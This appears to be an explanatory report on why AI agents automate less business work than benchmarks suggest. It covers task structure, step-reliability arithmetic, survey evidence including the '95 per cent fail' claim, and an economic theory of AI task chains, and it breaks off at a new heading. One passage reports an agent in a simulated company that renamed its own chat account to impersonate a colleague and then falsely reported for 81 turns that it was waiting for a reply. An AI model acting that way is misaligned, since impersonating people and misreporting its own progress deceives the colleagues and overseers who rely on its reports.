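# AI agents and business work: task structure and the gap between capability and deployed automation

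## Agents, workflows and what is meant by task structure

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or business software. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process invoices and prepare documents. Agents now do well on many tests of professional work, but companies have handed over less of that work than you would expect from the results. The deployment gap is the difference between the share of work agents can do in tests and the share companies give them. Task structure may partly explain this gap. It refers to the properties of a task, other than its intellectual difficulty, that affect whether an agent can do it.

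An agent acts, checks the result and acts again, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and stops. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into a model, which reads the information it is given and proposes an action, and a harness, which carries out the action and returns the result. The harness, also called the scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a budget. An agent's performance depends on both the model and the harness.

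### One invoice dispute

Before a company pays a supplier, it commonly compares the purchase order (what it ordered), the receipt (what arrived) and the invoice (what the supplier wants to be paid for). Harvard University's *Invoice Matching*, a guide for the university's buyers, gives the example of an order for five items and an invoice for seven, which puts the invoice on hold. Suppose the items are office chairs, the supplier has written to ask about payment, and a manager asks an agent to handle it.

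The agent reads the supplier's message and the invoice and drafts a plan to find the order, find the receipt, compare them and settle on a remedy. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as a search for an order number. The scaffold runs the search in the accounting system and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The order was for five chairs, but the agent looks up the receipt and finds that seven arrived. The plan has to change, because the supplier may be right. Someone in the office may have asked for two more by telephone, so the agent searches the correspondence, inspects what it finds and continues.

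The buyer has several remedies. When a department has to approve the extra spending, Ohio State University tells its staff to create a change order, which adds lines or funds to the purchase order. Staff can also request an override, which an approver may deny, or process a credit memo from the supplier that reduces the amount owed. The supplier does similar work. Invoiced's *Accounts Receivable Dispute Processes and Resolutions* describes an analyst who gathers the proof of delivery, asks the customer for missing documents and seeks a superior's approval before issuing the credit.

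A step is the smallest unit of work, such as looking up the order. A task is a piece of work that someone assigns as a whole, such as resolving the dispute. The workflow is the sequence of steps that produces the business result. Here it runs from the original order to a correct payment, and people do some of the steps. In assistance, which economists call augmentation, a human takes part in the work or checks it, as when the agent drafts a letter and a clerk reads it before sending. In automation, no human does or checks the step, as when the agent matches the records and releases the payment on its own. One workflow can contain both. A company might begin with a pilot, a limited trial on a few suppliers' invoices. The system is in production once the company relies on it for real work.

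Agents in late 2026 can do most of this. Mills reported in November, in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*, that they already check invoices against purchase orders inside large companies. With a suitable scaffold, coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can continue work across several days and sessions. Xu and colleagues note that these agents now do some of the checking and revising that people used to do.

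### Seven properties of the work

The chair dispute is easy for a trained clerk, and whether it is easy for an agent depends on seven things.

Tasks differ first in how complete their instructions are. A request may state the rule for deciding the dispute or leave the agent to find out what the manager wants. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build agents, includes a task of screening supplier invoices in which the model has to get the decision rule from the customer because the instructions omit it. Incomplete instructions can also lead a model to read a request too literally. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models as support staff for a simulated computer-parts shop. A customer wrote that the name under the account "should be set to Sarah Kim" to say who she was, but GPT-5 took this as an order to change the name.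 Supplying the missing instructions later does not fully solve the problem. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites an earlier result that performance falls by an average of 39 per cent when instructions arrive over several turns.

Checkability is how easily and reliably a person or system can tell whether work was done correctly. Anyone can confirm that seven is more than five, but it may take an audit to show whether the company should have paid for seven. Agents also find some errors in their own inputs harder to detect than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91 per cent of trials and a plausible wrong value in 59 per cent.

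A task also has a context, which is the information it requires, including company rules and habits. This information may be in the three records, or in an outdated manual and a colleague's memory of a phone call. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a synthetic case in which an agent handles a $45,000 invoice for professional services. The written procedure sends invoices under $50,000 down the standard approval route. A later policy had lowered that limit to $25,000, but nobody had updated the procedure. The vendor's record was also flagged for procurement review, but the agent did not act on the flag because the procedure did not mention it. Every tool call succeeded, the company paid, and internal auditors later found the mistake. A more capable model following the same procedure could easily make the same payment.

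System access varies just as much. One agent can read and change the accounts through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. A second agent may have only the screens that people use, or permission to view the accounts but not post to them. Integration is the work of connecting an agent to a company's data and software with the right permissions, but some barriers remain even after that work is done. For example, companies can configure Microsoft's accounting software to require approval before an invoice with discrepancies is posted, and a fully connected agent would still have to wait for that approval.

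The number and order of steps matter because a single lookup needs one correct call, while the dispute needs many, some of which depend on earlier results. Ritchie and colleagues asked models to list the customers who had bought a recalled product. The models had to search the catalogue for the product's identifier and then use it to search the orders. Two weaker models skipped the catalogue and searched the orders with the product's name where the identifier belonged. Order also affects how much effort it takes to hand a step over, since someone may have to check the work each time it passes from machine to person.

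Tasks differ in how much harm an error does and how easily it can be reversed. A bad draft wastes a minute, while a double payment has to be recovered from somebody else. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, studied a common cause of double payments, which is a system reply that leaves it unclear whether an action went through. They ran 15 openly available models on twelve tasks that change records. With clear replies, the models completed 70 of 180 runs. With unclear replies, they completed 67 when the action had gone through and 14 when it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs in which the unclear reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully retried the action. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which even frontier models duplicated a pending or repeated write in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes. Attaching a unique key to every write,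 so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat, cut the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent. This fix is made in the software around the model.

The last element is dependence on other people. An agent can match records alone, but it cannot make a manager approve an exception or a supplier answer a letter. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends when the agent delivers its result from work that stays open while others approve or contribute. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that handled the waiting badly in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, but it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns of the run that it was waiting for a reply.

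### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose the dispute takes n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n succeed is p^n. With p = 0.95 and n = 20, this is about 0.36, so an agent would finish just over a third of such disputes without an error. To succeed 95 per cent of the time over 20 steps, it would need p to be the twentieth root of 0.95, which is about 0.997, or roughly one error in 390 steps.

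In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that success falls to a level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. For an even chance of success, that is about 14 steps at p = 0.95 and 69 at p = 0.99. This gain of four percentage points would look minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task about five times as long.

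Businesses seldom let 20 steps run without a check. If a check catches and repairs a share c of the errors before the next step begins, the probability that a step leaves an uncorrected error is (1-p)(1-c), so success per step becomes 1-(1-p)(1-c). With p = 0.95 and c = 0.8, success is 1 - 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 per step and about 0.82 over 20 steps. In the table, the agent's p stays at 0.95 and only the check varies.

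| Share of errors caught and repaired (c) | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.95 |

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes such a check. The system split the reconciliation of a $47,832.15 invoice against a contract into eight actions and had five agents vote on each. On the seventh action, one agent added up a column incorrectly. The system then enlarged the panel to nine agents, which voted eight to one for the correct sum, and the reconciliation correctly identified an overcharge of $234.18. Voting works well against errors like this, which different agents are unlikely to make together. It would help little with the $45,000 invoice, because every voter would have read the same outdated manual. The value of c therefore depends heavily on whether the checker has information that the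 worker lacked.

The formula holds only if every step is necessary and equally likely to succeed, success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next, any unrepaired error ruins the result, and the check never introduces errors into correct work. Real agents depart from these conditions in ways that can make their success rate higher or lower than the formula predicts.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that p^n can underestimate how often models complete long tasks. It tested 19 models on single subtasks in simulated business systems, then on chains of up to 20 subtasks in the same systems. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of the single subtasks, so p^n predicts a pass rate of about 35 per cent on chains of 20, but the actual rate was 72.7 per cent. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to grading, because a chain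 could pass without a separate check of every intermediate result. They attribute the rest to correlation between subtasks. Models that handle the early parts of a system tend to handle the later parts too, so failures cluster in a few places.

*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) treats p^n as an upper bound because errors are often correlated and can cascade. But correlation alone would raise the success rate above p^n. If a model either succeeded at every step in a system or failed at every step, 95 per cent success per step would mean 95 per cent success over any number of steps. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would imply, and also attributes this to positive correlation. A faster fall needs some other cause, such as harder steps or a p that drops during the run.

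Some evidence suggests that p falls during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. These pooled figures can't rule out that later steps were simply harder. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by having models keep a running total of numbers from a list, a task in which every step is equally easy. The more mistakes they inserted into the record of a model's earlier answers, the worse the model did afterwards. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Under the strict formula, a second error makes no difference because the run has already failed. But when errors can be repaired, an error that makes further errors more likely also makes repair harder.

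Evidence from tasks of different lengths points the other way. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord withdrew his earlier suggestion that agents fail at a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks agents can complete, and found for every model that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than a constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones. This need not contradict the falling accuracy within runs, because Hamilton compared success across many tasks and did not follow single runs step by step. The estimates for high reliability are more awkward for a business, because two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty on how long a task agents can complete 99 per cent of the time.

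Recovery may matter more than any of this. Wang and colleagues built a model with made-up numbers in which, at each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 and a run with an error fails for good with probability 0.05. If agents never recover, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If they recover with probability 0.25 per step, about six-tenths do. Wang and colleagues also had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error was present before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. A sample of failures cannot show how often agents repair their errors, so it gives no value for c, but it does suggest that many of the failures could have been caught with information already available. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists how errors build up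 over long runs as an open question, and p^n is best read as a baseline.

### The models, the work or the firms

Ritchie and colleagues concluded that companies kept tight control over their agents because of real limits in what the models could do. The best model they tested, in December 2025, failed about 40 per cent of the shop's tasks. Models have improved a good deal since.

Others blame the firms, including Sanjeev Vohra of the services company Genpact, who told Mills that "technology is not a problem". Vohra thinks companies struggle to change how work gets done around the AI. Genpact's survey of 2,005 executives found that 79 per cent had agents in production, but on average only 49 per cent of the AI projects they had funded over two years had delivered the expected value. The executives were assessing their own projects, and Genpact has an interest in the result. Lazzaro (2026),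 in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, heard something similar from Adobe, Salesforce and two other large companies, where agents succeeded in fewer, more targeted deployments and with teams willing to redesign their workflows.

An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes between 36 and 95 per cent of its 20-step tasks, depending on the checks that the work allows. The deployment gap could therefore be due to the work, as well as to the models or the firms. If the models are the cause, better models should close the gap with no change to the work. If the work is the cause, the same model should succeed at one kind of task and fail at another of similar difficulty. If the firms are the cause, companies with the same model and the same work should get very different results.

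## How many company projects reach production, and the claim that 95 per cent fail

The best-known figure for the deployment gap is that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilots fail, but the data behind it support a much weaker claim. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents to find and work with one another. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, told readers of a newsletter for finance chiefs that nearly all company pilots were "stuck at the starting line", and the figure soon unsettled investors.

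### What the 95 per cent refers to

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Fortune (2025) described the sample differently, as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Challapally and colleagues used their interviews to estimate what share of organisations had reached each stage with general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and with tools that a vendor or the company had built for a particular job.

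| Share of organisations that had | General-purpose tools | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 95 per cent is every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell. It includes the 40 per cent that had never looked at a task-specific tool and another 40 per cent that had looked at one but not run a pilot. It leaves out general-purpose tools, which 40 per cent of organisations had put to use. Of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool, 5 in every 20, or 25 per cent, succeeded. The same calculation for general-purpose tools gives 80 per cent.

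The numbers are also very small. If all 52 organisations answered, 20 per cent is about ten of them and 5 per cent is two or three. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true share of about 2 to 16 per cent. This sample was not random, and Challapally and colleagues warn that organisations willing to discuss their AI problems may differ from those that declined.

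The definition of success differs between the chart note, the appendix and the summary. In the note, a tool is successfully implemented if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss). In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators. In the summary, the 5 per cent are pilots "extracting millions in value", but the other 95 per cent are organisations "getting zero return". A tool that saves every clerk half an hour a day could meet the note's definition and fail the summary's, although its return would be hard to measure rather than zero. One head of procurement at a drug company asked the interviewers how to justify such a tool to the chief executive when it would not directly affect revenue.

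Timing also lowers the count, because the interviewers asked about pilots launched since January 2024 and large companies took nine months or longer to move from pilot to full implementation. A company that began a pilot in the autumn of 2024 could have been on schedule but unfinished when the research ended. Challapally and colleagues concede that their six-month observation period may understate success.

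Another of their findings is hard to reconcile with the 95 per cent claim. They write that tools developed with an outside partner reached deployment about 67 per cent of the time, and tools built in-house about 33 per cent. At those rates, at least a third of projects reached deployment. Either "deployment" is a much looser standard than "successful implementation", or the percentages mean something else. The table's heading is "% of Deployments", which suggests that two-thirds of the tools in use came from partners. In that case, the success rate of each approach is unknown. Challapally and colleagues admit that they had no precise data on how many projects companies had started, which is needed to calculate a failure rate for pilots.

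Critics found some of these problems within weeks. BigDATAwire objected that the report barely explains how it arrived at the 95 per cent and that it counts pilots with some benefit as failures. An employee of the software vendor Paid complained in *MIT's 95% AI failure rate is wrong*, on arnon.dk, that a two-week technical experiment would count as a failure because it never went into production. That objection also applies to the 25 per cent, since companies run some pilots to rule an idea out. Fortune thought the result was broadly in line with earlier surveys, but one of them, by S&P Global, found that companies had abandoned only 42 per cent of their generative AI pilots.

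### The explanation NANDA offers

Challapally and colleagues attribute the failures to a "learning gap", meaning that most tools do not retain feedback, adapt to the company or improve with use. Their best example is a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool. The lawyer preferred to draft with ChatGPT, although the vendor claimed its tool used the same underlying model. If the vendor was right, the difference lay in the scaffold. But the lawyer would not use ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it lacked context. It had no record of clients' preferences or earlier edits, and it repeated its mistakes.

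Other interviews also suggest that the structure of the work affects whether a tool succeeds. The tools that succeeded summarised and routed calls, processed contracts and forms, or wrote repetitive code. Those that struggled had to follow complex internal logic or a company's own rules of thumb. In procurement, tools for sorting spending into categories succeeded quickly, while attempts to automate the whole process failed. When users were asked whether they would give a task to AI or to a junior colleague, 70 per cent chose AI for quick jobs such as emails and summaries, but 90 per cent chose the colleague for projects lasting several weeks.

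The largest savings fit the same pattern. Some companies saved between $2 million and $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing. A company has to standardise a process and specify it clearly before it can outsource it, and that preparation probably helps an AI system too. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it doesn't include how many projects of each kind succeeded.

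The report also contains evidence for the rival explanations. Challapally and colleagues list model quality among the "myths" about what holds AI back, but people at the 52 organisations rated concern about output quality as the second-biggest obstacle. They rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest, which supports those who blame the firms. A later chapter calls organisational design the dominant barrier. NANDA also has an interest in the diagnosis, because the report recommends agents with memory and names NANDA's own framework as part of the infrastructure they will need. Fortune saw no sign that this had skewed the results but advised readers to consider the source. The complaint about memory is also dated, now that coding agents can carry work across several days and sessions.

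### How many firms use AI at all

Official statistics are based on far larger samples but a much simpler question. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses, drawn in rotation from a sample of 1.2 million, asking whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. In the period that ended on 1 November 2026, 25.0 per cent had, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. A year earlier it was 17.3 per cent. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated a much higher average of 40.7 per cent for companies with 250 or more employees over the six surveys to early October.

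The wording of the question can have a large effect on measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent of businesses said yes. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 18 per cent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), mostly because a company that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could now say yes. A second change made little difference. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, and the share went from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent and then to 25.0.

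What firms do with AI matters more for the deployment gap than whether they use it. The Bureau asked businesses about this between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 117,000 replied, roughly one in ten of those it approached. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57 per cent of the firms with AI used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 per cent used it only to augment tasks. Among firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number.

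These figures give a rough upper limit on the share of firms that had automated tasks. If 66 per cent of firms using AI only augmented tasks, at most 34 per cent had replaced any. Since 18 per cent of firms used AI, that is about 6 per cent of all firms. Only 29 per cent of those had replaced more than a small number of tasks, which is just under 2 per cent of all firms. The true share was probably lower, because the 34 per cent includes firms that used AI to create new tasks, and because a firm can replace a task and still have someone check the result. The limit would be higher as a share of employment, because large firms use AI more, and it has presumably risen since then as adoption has grown.

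### What executives report

The same winter, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks and a university to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI on average. In the United States, the figure was 78 per cent, compared with the Census Bureau's 18 per cent.

Part of the difference comes from weighting. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 per cent of US firms but account for 56.2 per cent of employment, as TechInformed points out, so a figure that weights firms by their staff will be much higher than one that counts every firm equally. But when the Census researchers weighted their own data this way, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, adoption rose only from 18 to 32 per cent, which accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points. Most of the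 rest must come from who answered and what they were asked. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list of technologies that included machine learning for data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and asked which their firm currently used. Only 41 per cent of firms across the four countries used language models to generate text, the item on the list closest to an agent.

More than 90 per cent of the executives reported that AI had no impact on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 per cent reported none on productivity, defined as sales per employee. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5 per cent, which gave an average productivity gain of 0.29 per cent over the three years. In a revised version of the paper, which Orrell (2026) summarised in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* in October, 78 per cent of firms used AI and the gain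 was 0.2 percentage points a year. The executives expected a gain of 0.6 points a year over the next three years.

The 89 per cent is not a failure rate. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, which is too little to expect an effect on sales per employee. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's latest supplement, 95.7 per cent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in six months, while 2.3 per cent reported an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. The 95.7 per cent is not a failure rate either, because a company may be pleased with a tool that leaves its headcount unchanged.

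Executives can also miss an effect. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, matched Danish firms' answers about AI to monthly records of every wage payment, and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. Firms that first used AI in 2023 fell further behind that trend than other firms did, by 6 per cent after two years and 11 per cent by late 2025. The whole difference came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, and was due to less hiring, not layoffs. A manager who has dismissed nobody could easily report in a survey that AI had no effect on jobs. However, the firms chose to adopt AI, so some other change in their business may explain part of the shortfall.

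### Why the figures range so widely

Surveys about returns have produced much more favourable results than NANDA's. In a survey that Anthropic commissioned, 80 per cent of respondents reported returns. Anthropic sells AI models and agents to companies, so it benefits when buyers believe that others are profiting. The respondents were also judging decisions that they or their colleagues had made. In Genpact's survey, 49 per cent of projects delivered the expected value, which is a stricter test because a project can bring some return and still fall short of its business case.

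| Figure | Share of what | What counts as a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (NANDA, 2025) | Organisations, including those that never tried | Marked and sustained impact from a task-specific tool, as interviewees described it |
| 25% (same data) | Organisations that ran a pilot | The same |
| 49% (Genpact, 2026) | AI projects funded over two years | Expected value delivered, in executives' judgement |
| 80% (Anthropic's survey) | Respondents | Returns, as respondents reported them |
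| 25% (Census Bureau, November 2026) | US businesses with employees | Any use of AI in the last two weeks |
| 69% (Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26) | Firms in four countries | Current use of any technology on a list |
| 41% (Allen, November 2025) | US workers | Use of generative AI for work |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys, takes the figure in the last row from a survey of individuals. Workers can adopt AI before their employers do. Challapally and colleagues found that staff regularly used personal AI tools at over 90 per cent of the companies they surveyed, while only 40 per cent of companies had bought a subscription. If an employee drafts letters with a private account, a survey of workers would count that use, but a survey of firms might not.

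Differing uses of the word "agent" add to the confusion. Challapally and colleagues define agentic systems as those with lasting memory that learn from their interactions. The Census Bureau gives "virtual agents" as an example of AI, which would cover a website chatbot that only answers questions. Neither matches a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. Genpact found that 79 per cent of the executives it surveyed had agents in production, but this cannot be true of businesses in general, because only a quarter of American businesses use AI of any kind.

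### The size of the gap

None of these surveys measures the share of a company's work that agents do, so they can't be used to calculate the gap between benchmark scores and deployed automation. They do give a rough success rate for pilots. If NANDA's ten or so organisations and Genpact's executives are any guide, a company that pilots a custom AI tool has perhaps a one-in-four to one-in-two chance of getting what it wanted, far above the 5 per cent implied by the claim that 95 per cent fail.

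The gap between using AI and handing work over to it is much wider. In the winter of 2025–26, at most about 2 per cent of US firms had replaced more than a small number of tasks. At about the same time, the best model that Ritchie and colleagues tested completed about 60 per cent of the jobs in their simulated computer-parts shop. The first figure counts firms and the second counts tasks, and a simulated shop is easier to work in than a real one, but the difference is large enough that it would remain after substantial corrections. Adoption has grown since, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), based mostly on analysis done in June, still found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The surveys don't show how many of those firms have work that agents would do badly and how many have not tried them.

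## Why the order of steps matters: the theory of AI task chains

Even a firm that knows exactly which steps AI can do may have good reason to hand over few of them. If those steps lie among others that AI does badly, someone has to check the AI's work repeatedly, and the checks can cost more than the AI saves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds an economic theory on this idea. It treats production as an ordered sequence in which the firm has to complete every step, whereas economists usually treat a job as a list of independent tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one more cheaply. In an ordered sequence, whether AI should do a step depends partly on who does the steps before and after it.

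### The cost of a chain

The firm can assign a step to a person, augment it by having AI do it and a person check the result, or automate it by having AI do it without its own check. A chain is an unbroken run of AI steps with one human check at the end, so the firm augments the last step and automates the ones before it. A single augmented step counts as a chain of length one.

In the theory, automation is possible only inside a chain, because a person must check the work wherever it returns from AI to a person. This may partly explain why two-thirds of the AI-using firms in the Census data only augmented tasks, since a firm with few suitable steps in a row could not automate any. But the rule is an assumption, and in practice companies let software complete some single steps unchecked, such as sorting incoming mail, because errors there do little harm.

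Write m_i for the minutes a person needs to do step i by hand, v_i for the minutes it takes to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and q_i for the probability that the attempt succeeds. If an attempt fails, the AI tries again until it succeeds, which takes 1/q_i attempts on average. An augmented step therefore costs v_i/q_i minutes. In a chain from step a to step b, the AI has to get every step right in the same attempt, but the person checks only step b:

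cost of a chain = v_b / (q_a × … × q_b)

The probabilities multiply, as they do in p^n, so a longer chain needs more attempts. Each attempt still needs only one check, however long the chain is. The firm divides the sequence into manual steps and chains, and chooses the division with the lowest total:

total cost = (sum of m_i over the manual steps) + (sum of v_b / (q_a × … × q_b) over the chains)

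Demirer and colleagues count human time as the only cost and treat the AI's runs as free, as they would be under a flat subscription. The number of ways to divide the work grows exponentially with the number of steps, but they prove that a firm can still find the cheapest one.

### A dispute in three steps

Suppose AI handles the chair dispute in three steps (the numbers here are invented). It compares the records, decides whether the buyer asked for two extra chairs, and drafts a reply to the supplier. The AI succeeds at these steps with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. A person would need 10, 6 and 10 minutes to do them. A check takes 4 minutes.

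Taken alone, the decision is faster by hand, at 6 minutes against 4/0.5 = 8 with AI. The other two steps are faster with AI, at 4/0.9 or about 4.4 minutes each. A firm that judged each step separately would therefore keep the decision manual and spend 4.4 + 6 + 4.4, or about 14.9 minutes. If it puts all three steps in one chain, the AI succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405, and the work takes 4/0.405, or about 9.9 minutes. The chain saves about five minutes even though the AI is bad at the decision, because giving that step to a person means stopping the AI halfway and checking its work twice.

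Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example. The first step takes a person 25 minutes to do or to check, and AI gets it right 95 per cent of the time. The second takes a person 6 minutes, and AI succeeds at it only 30 per cent of the time. The third is easy for AI and takes 4 minutes to check. Chaining only the second and third steps takes 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 if a person does the second. Chaining all three takes 15.6 minutes, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whoever does it faster. It makes sense to give AI the second step only because it lies between the slow first step and the check at the end.

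These savings depend on the theory's assumption that a check at the end catches every error and takes no longer for a longer chain. In the dispute, a clerk who reads a well-written letter can't tell whether the decision was right without going back to the correspondence. If that lengthened the check from 4 minutes to just over 6, the chain would cost as much as making the decision by hand. Demirer and colleagues reply that chaining still saves money as long as the extra checking costs less than doing the added step separately. But the firm pays for the extra minutes on every attempt, and this chain needs about two and a half attempts per success, so a small increase is enough to cancel the saving.

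Retrying also has to be harmless and useful. An agent can redraft a letter any number of times, but if a failed attempt has already sent a payment, someone has to fix it. And a retry helps only if the next attempt might succeed. An agent that follows an outdated manual will make the same mistake each time, so its true cost is far above v/q. The theory therefore fits drafting and analysis much better than posting transactions.

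### Clusters and the fragmentation index

Two workflows made of identical steps can differ in how much AI they can use, depending on the order of the steps. Demirer and colleagues show this with a workflow of two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 to check if AI does it, and AI succeeds with probability 0.7. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand or 3.5 to check, and AI succeeds with probability 0.3. Even an easy step takes longer with AI when done on its own, because repeating failed attempts brings the expected time to 6/0.7, or about 8.6 minutes. If easy and hard steps alternate, every possible chain also takes longer than manual work, so the firm does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps come first, AI can do both with a single check at the end, which takes 6/0.49, or 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand. AI then does half the steps,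 and the total falls to 24.2 minutes.

The fragmentation index is a single number for how scattered the AI-able steps are. To define it, Demirer and colleagues set the cost of every check to one unit of time and imagine a planner who can foresee which steps the AI would get right at the first attempt. For each step that would fail, the planner pays for manual work or for repeated AI attempts, whichever is cheaper. For each unbroken run of steps that would succeed, the planner pays for a single check, or for manual work if that costs less. The index is the planner's average cost over all possible patterns of success and failure. When every step takes at least as long by hand as a check does, it simplifies to:

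FI = Σ (1 − q_i) × min(m_i, 1/q_i) + Σ q_i − Σ q_(i−1) × q_i

The first sum is the expected cost of the steps that fail. The other two together give the expected number of unbroken runs of successful steps, because a run begins whenever a step succeeds and the one before it did not. Only the last sum depends on the order. With the success probabilities from the four-step example, that sum is 0.63 when easy and hard steps alternate and 0.79 when the easy ones come first, so clustering lowers the index by 0.16.

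Demirer and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the index lies between a quarter and five quarters of the firm's lowest possible cost. So a workflow with a very high index is expensive however the firm uses AI. But the range is too wide for ranking similar workflows, because two with the same lowest cost could have indexes that differ by a factor of five.

### Why better AI can change little and then much

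In the invoice dispute, the best arrangement depends on how likely the AI is to get the decision right. Only that probability varies in the table. Times are in minutes.

| Success at the decision | All three steps in a chain | Decision by hand | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.4 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 0.3 | 16.5 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 0.4 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 12.3 |
| 0.6 | 8.2 | 14.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | 7.1 | 14.9 | 7.1 |
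| 0.9 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

The chain starts to save time when the AI's probability of success reaches about 0.33. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore saves the firm nothing, even though it triples the AI's success rate. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 saves about four minutes, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 saves only a minute and a half. A company that ran a pilot at 0.3 could correctly decide against the chain, but a small improvement in the AI could make that decision wrong a few months later.

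Demirer and colleagues get the same result when AI improves at every step at once. They write the success probability as q_i = α^d_i, where α is the general quality of the AI, from 0 to 1, and d_i is the difficulty of the step. In their two-step example, the difficulties are 1 and 11. Below α = 0.5, the firm uses no AI. From 0.5 to about 0.92, it uses AI for the easy step alone, and the total time falls from 14 minutes to a little over 10. Above that, it chains both steps, and the total time falls to 4 minutes as α approaches 1, so the rise from 0.92 to 1 saves more time than the rise from 0.5 to 0.92.

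They compare this with the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues described in 2021. A new general technology often adds little to measured productivity at first, or lowers it, and adds much more once firms have reorganised production around it. Steam engines, electricity and computers all followed this path. The theory predicts the slow start and the later acceleration but not the dip, because a firm that gains nothing from AI keeps its old arrangement at its old cost. Economists usually attribute the dip to the money and effort that firms put into reorganising before they see a return, but in the theory, rearranging the steps is instant and free.

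That omission matters for the dispute over whether the models or the firms are to blame. If AI is below the threshold in most workflows, executives would be right to say that it has not affected productivity, as 89 per cent did in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, and no firm would be at fault. But to explain why a firm above the threshold would wait, the theory would need to include a cost of changing the way people work.

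### Changing the jobs as well

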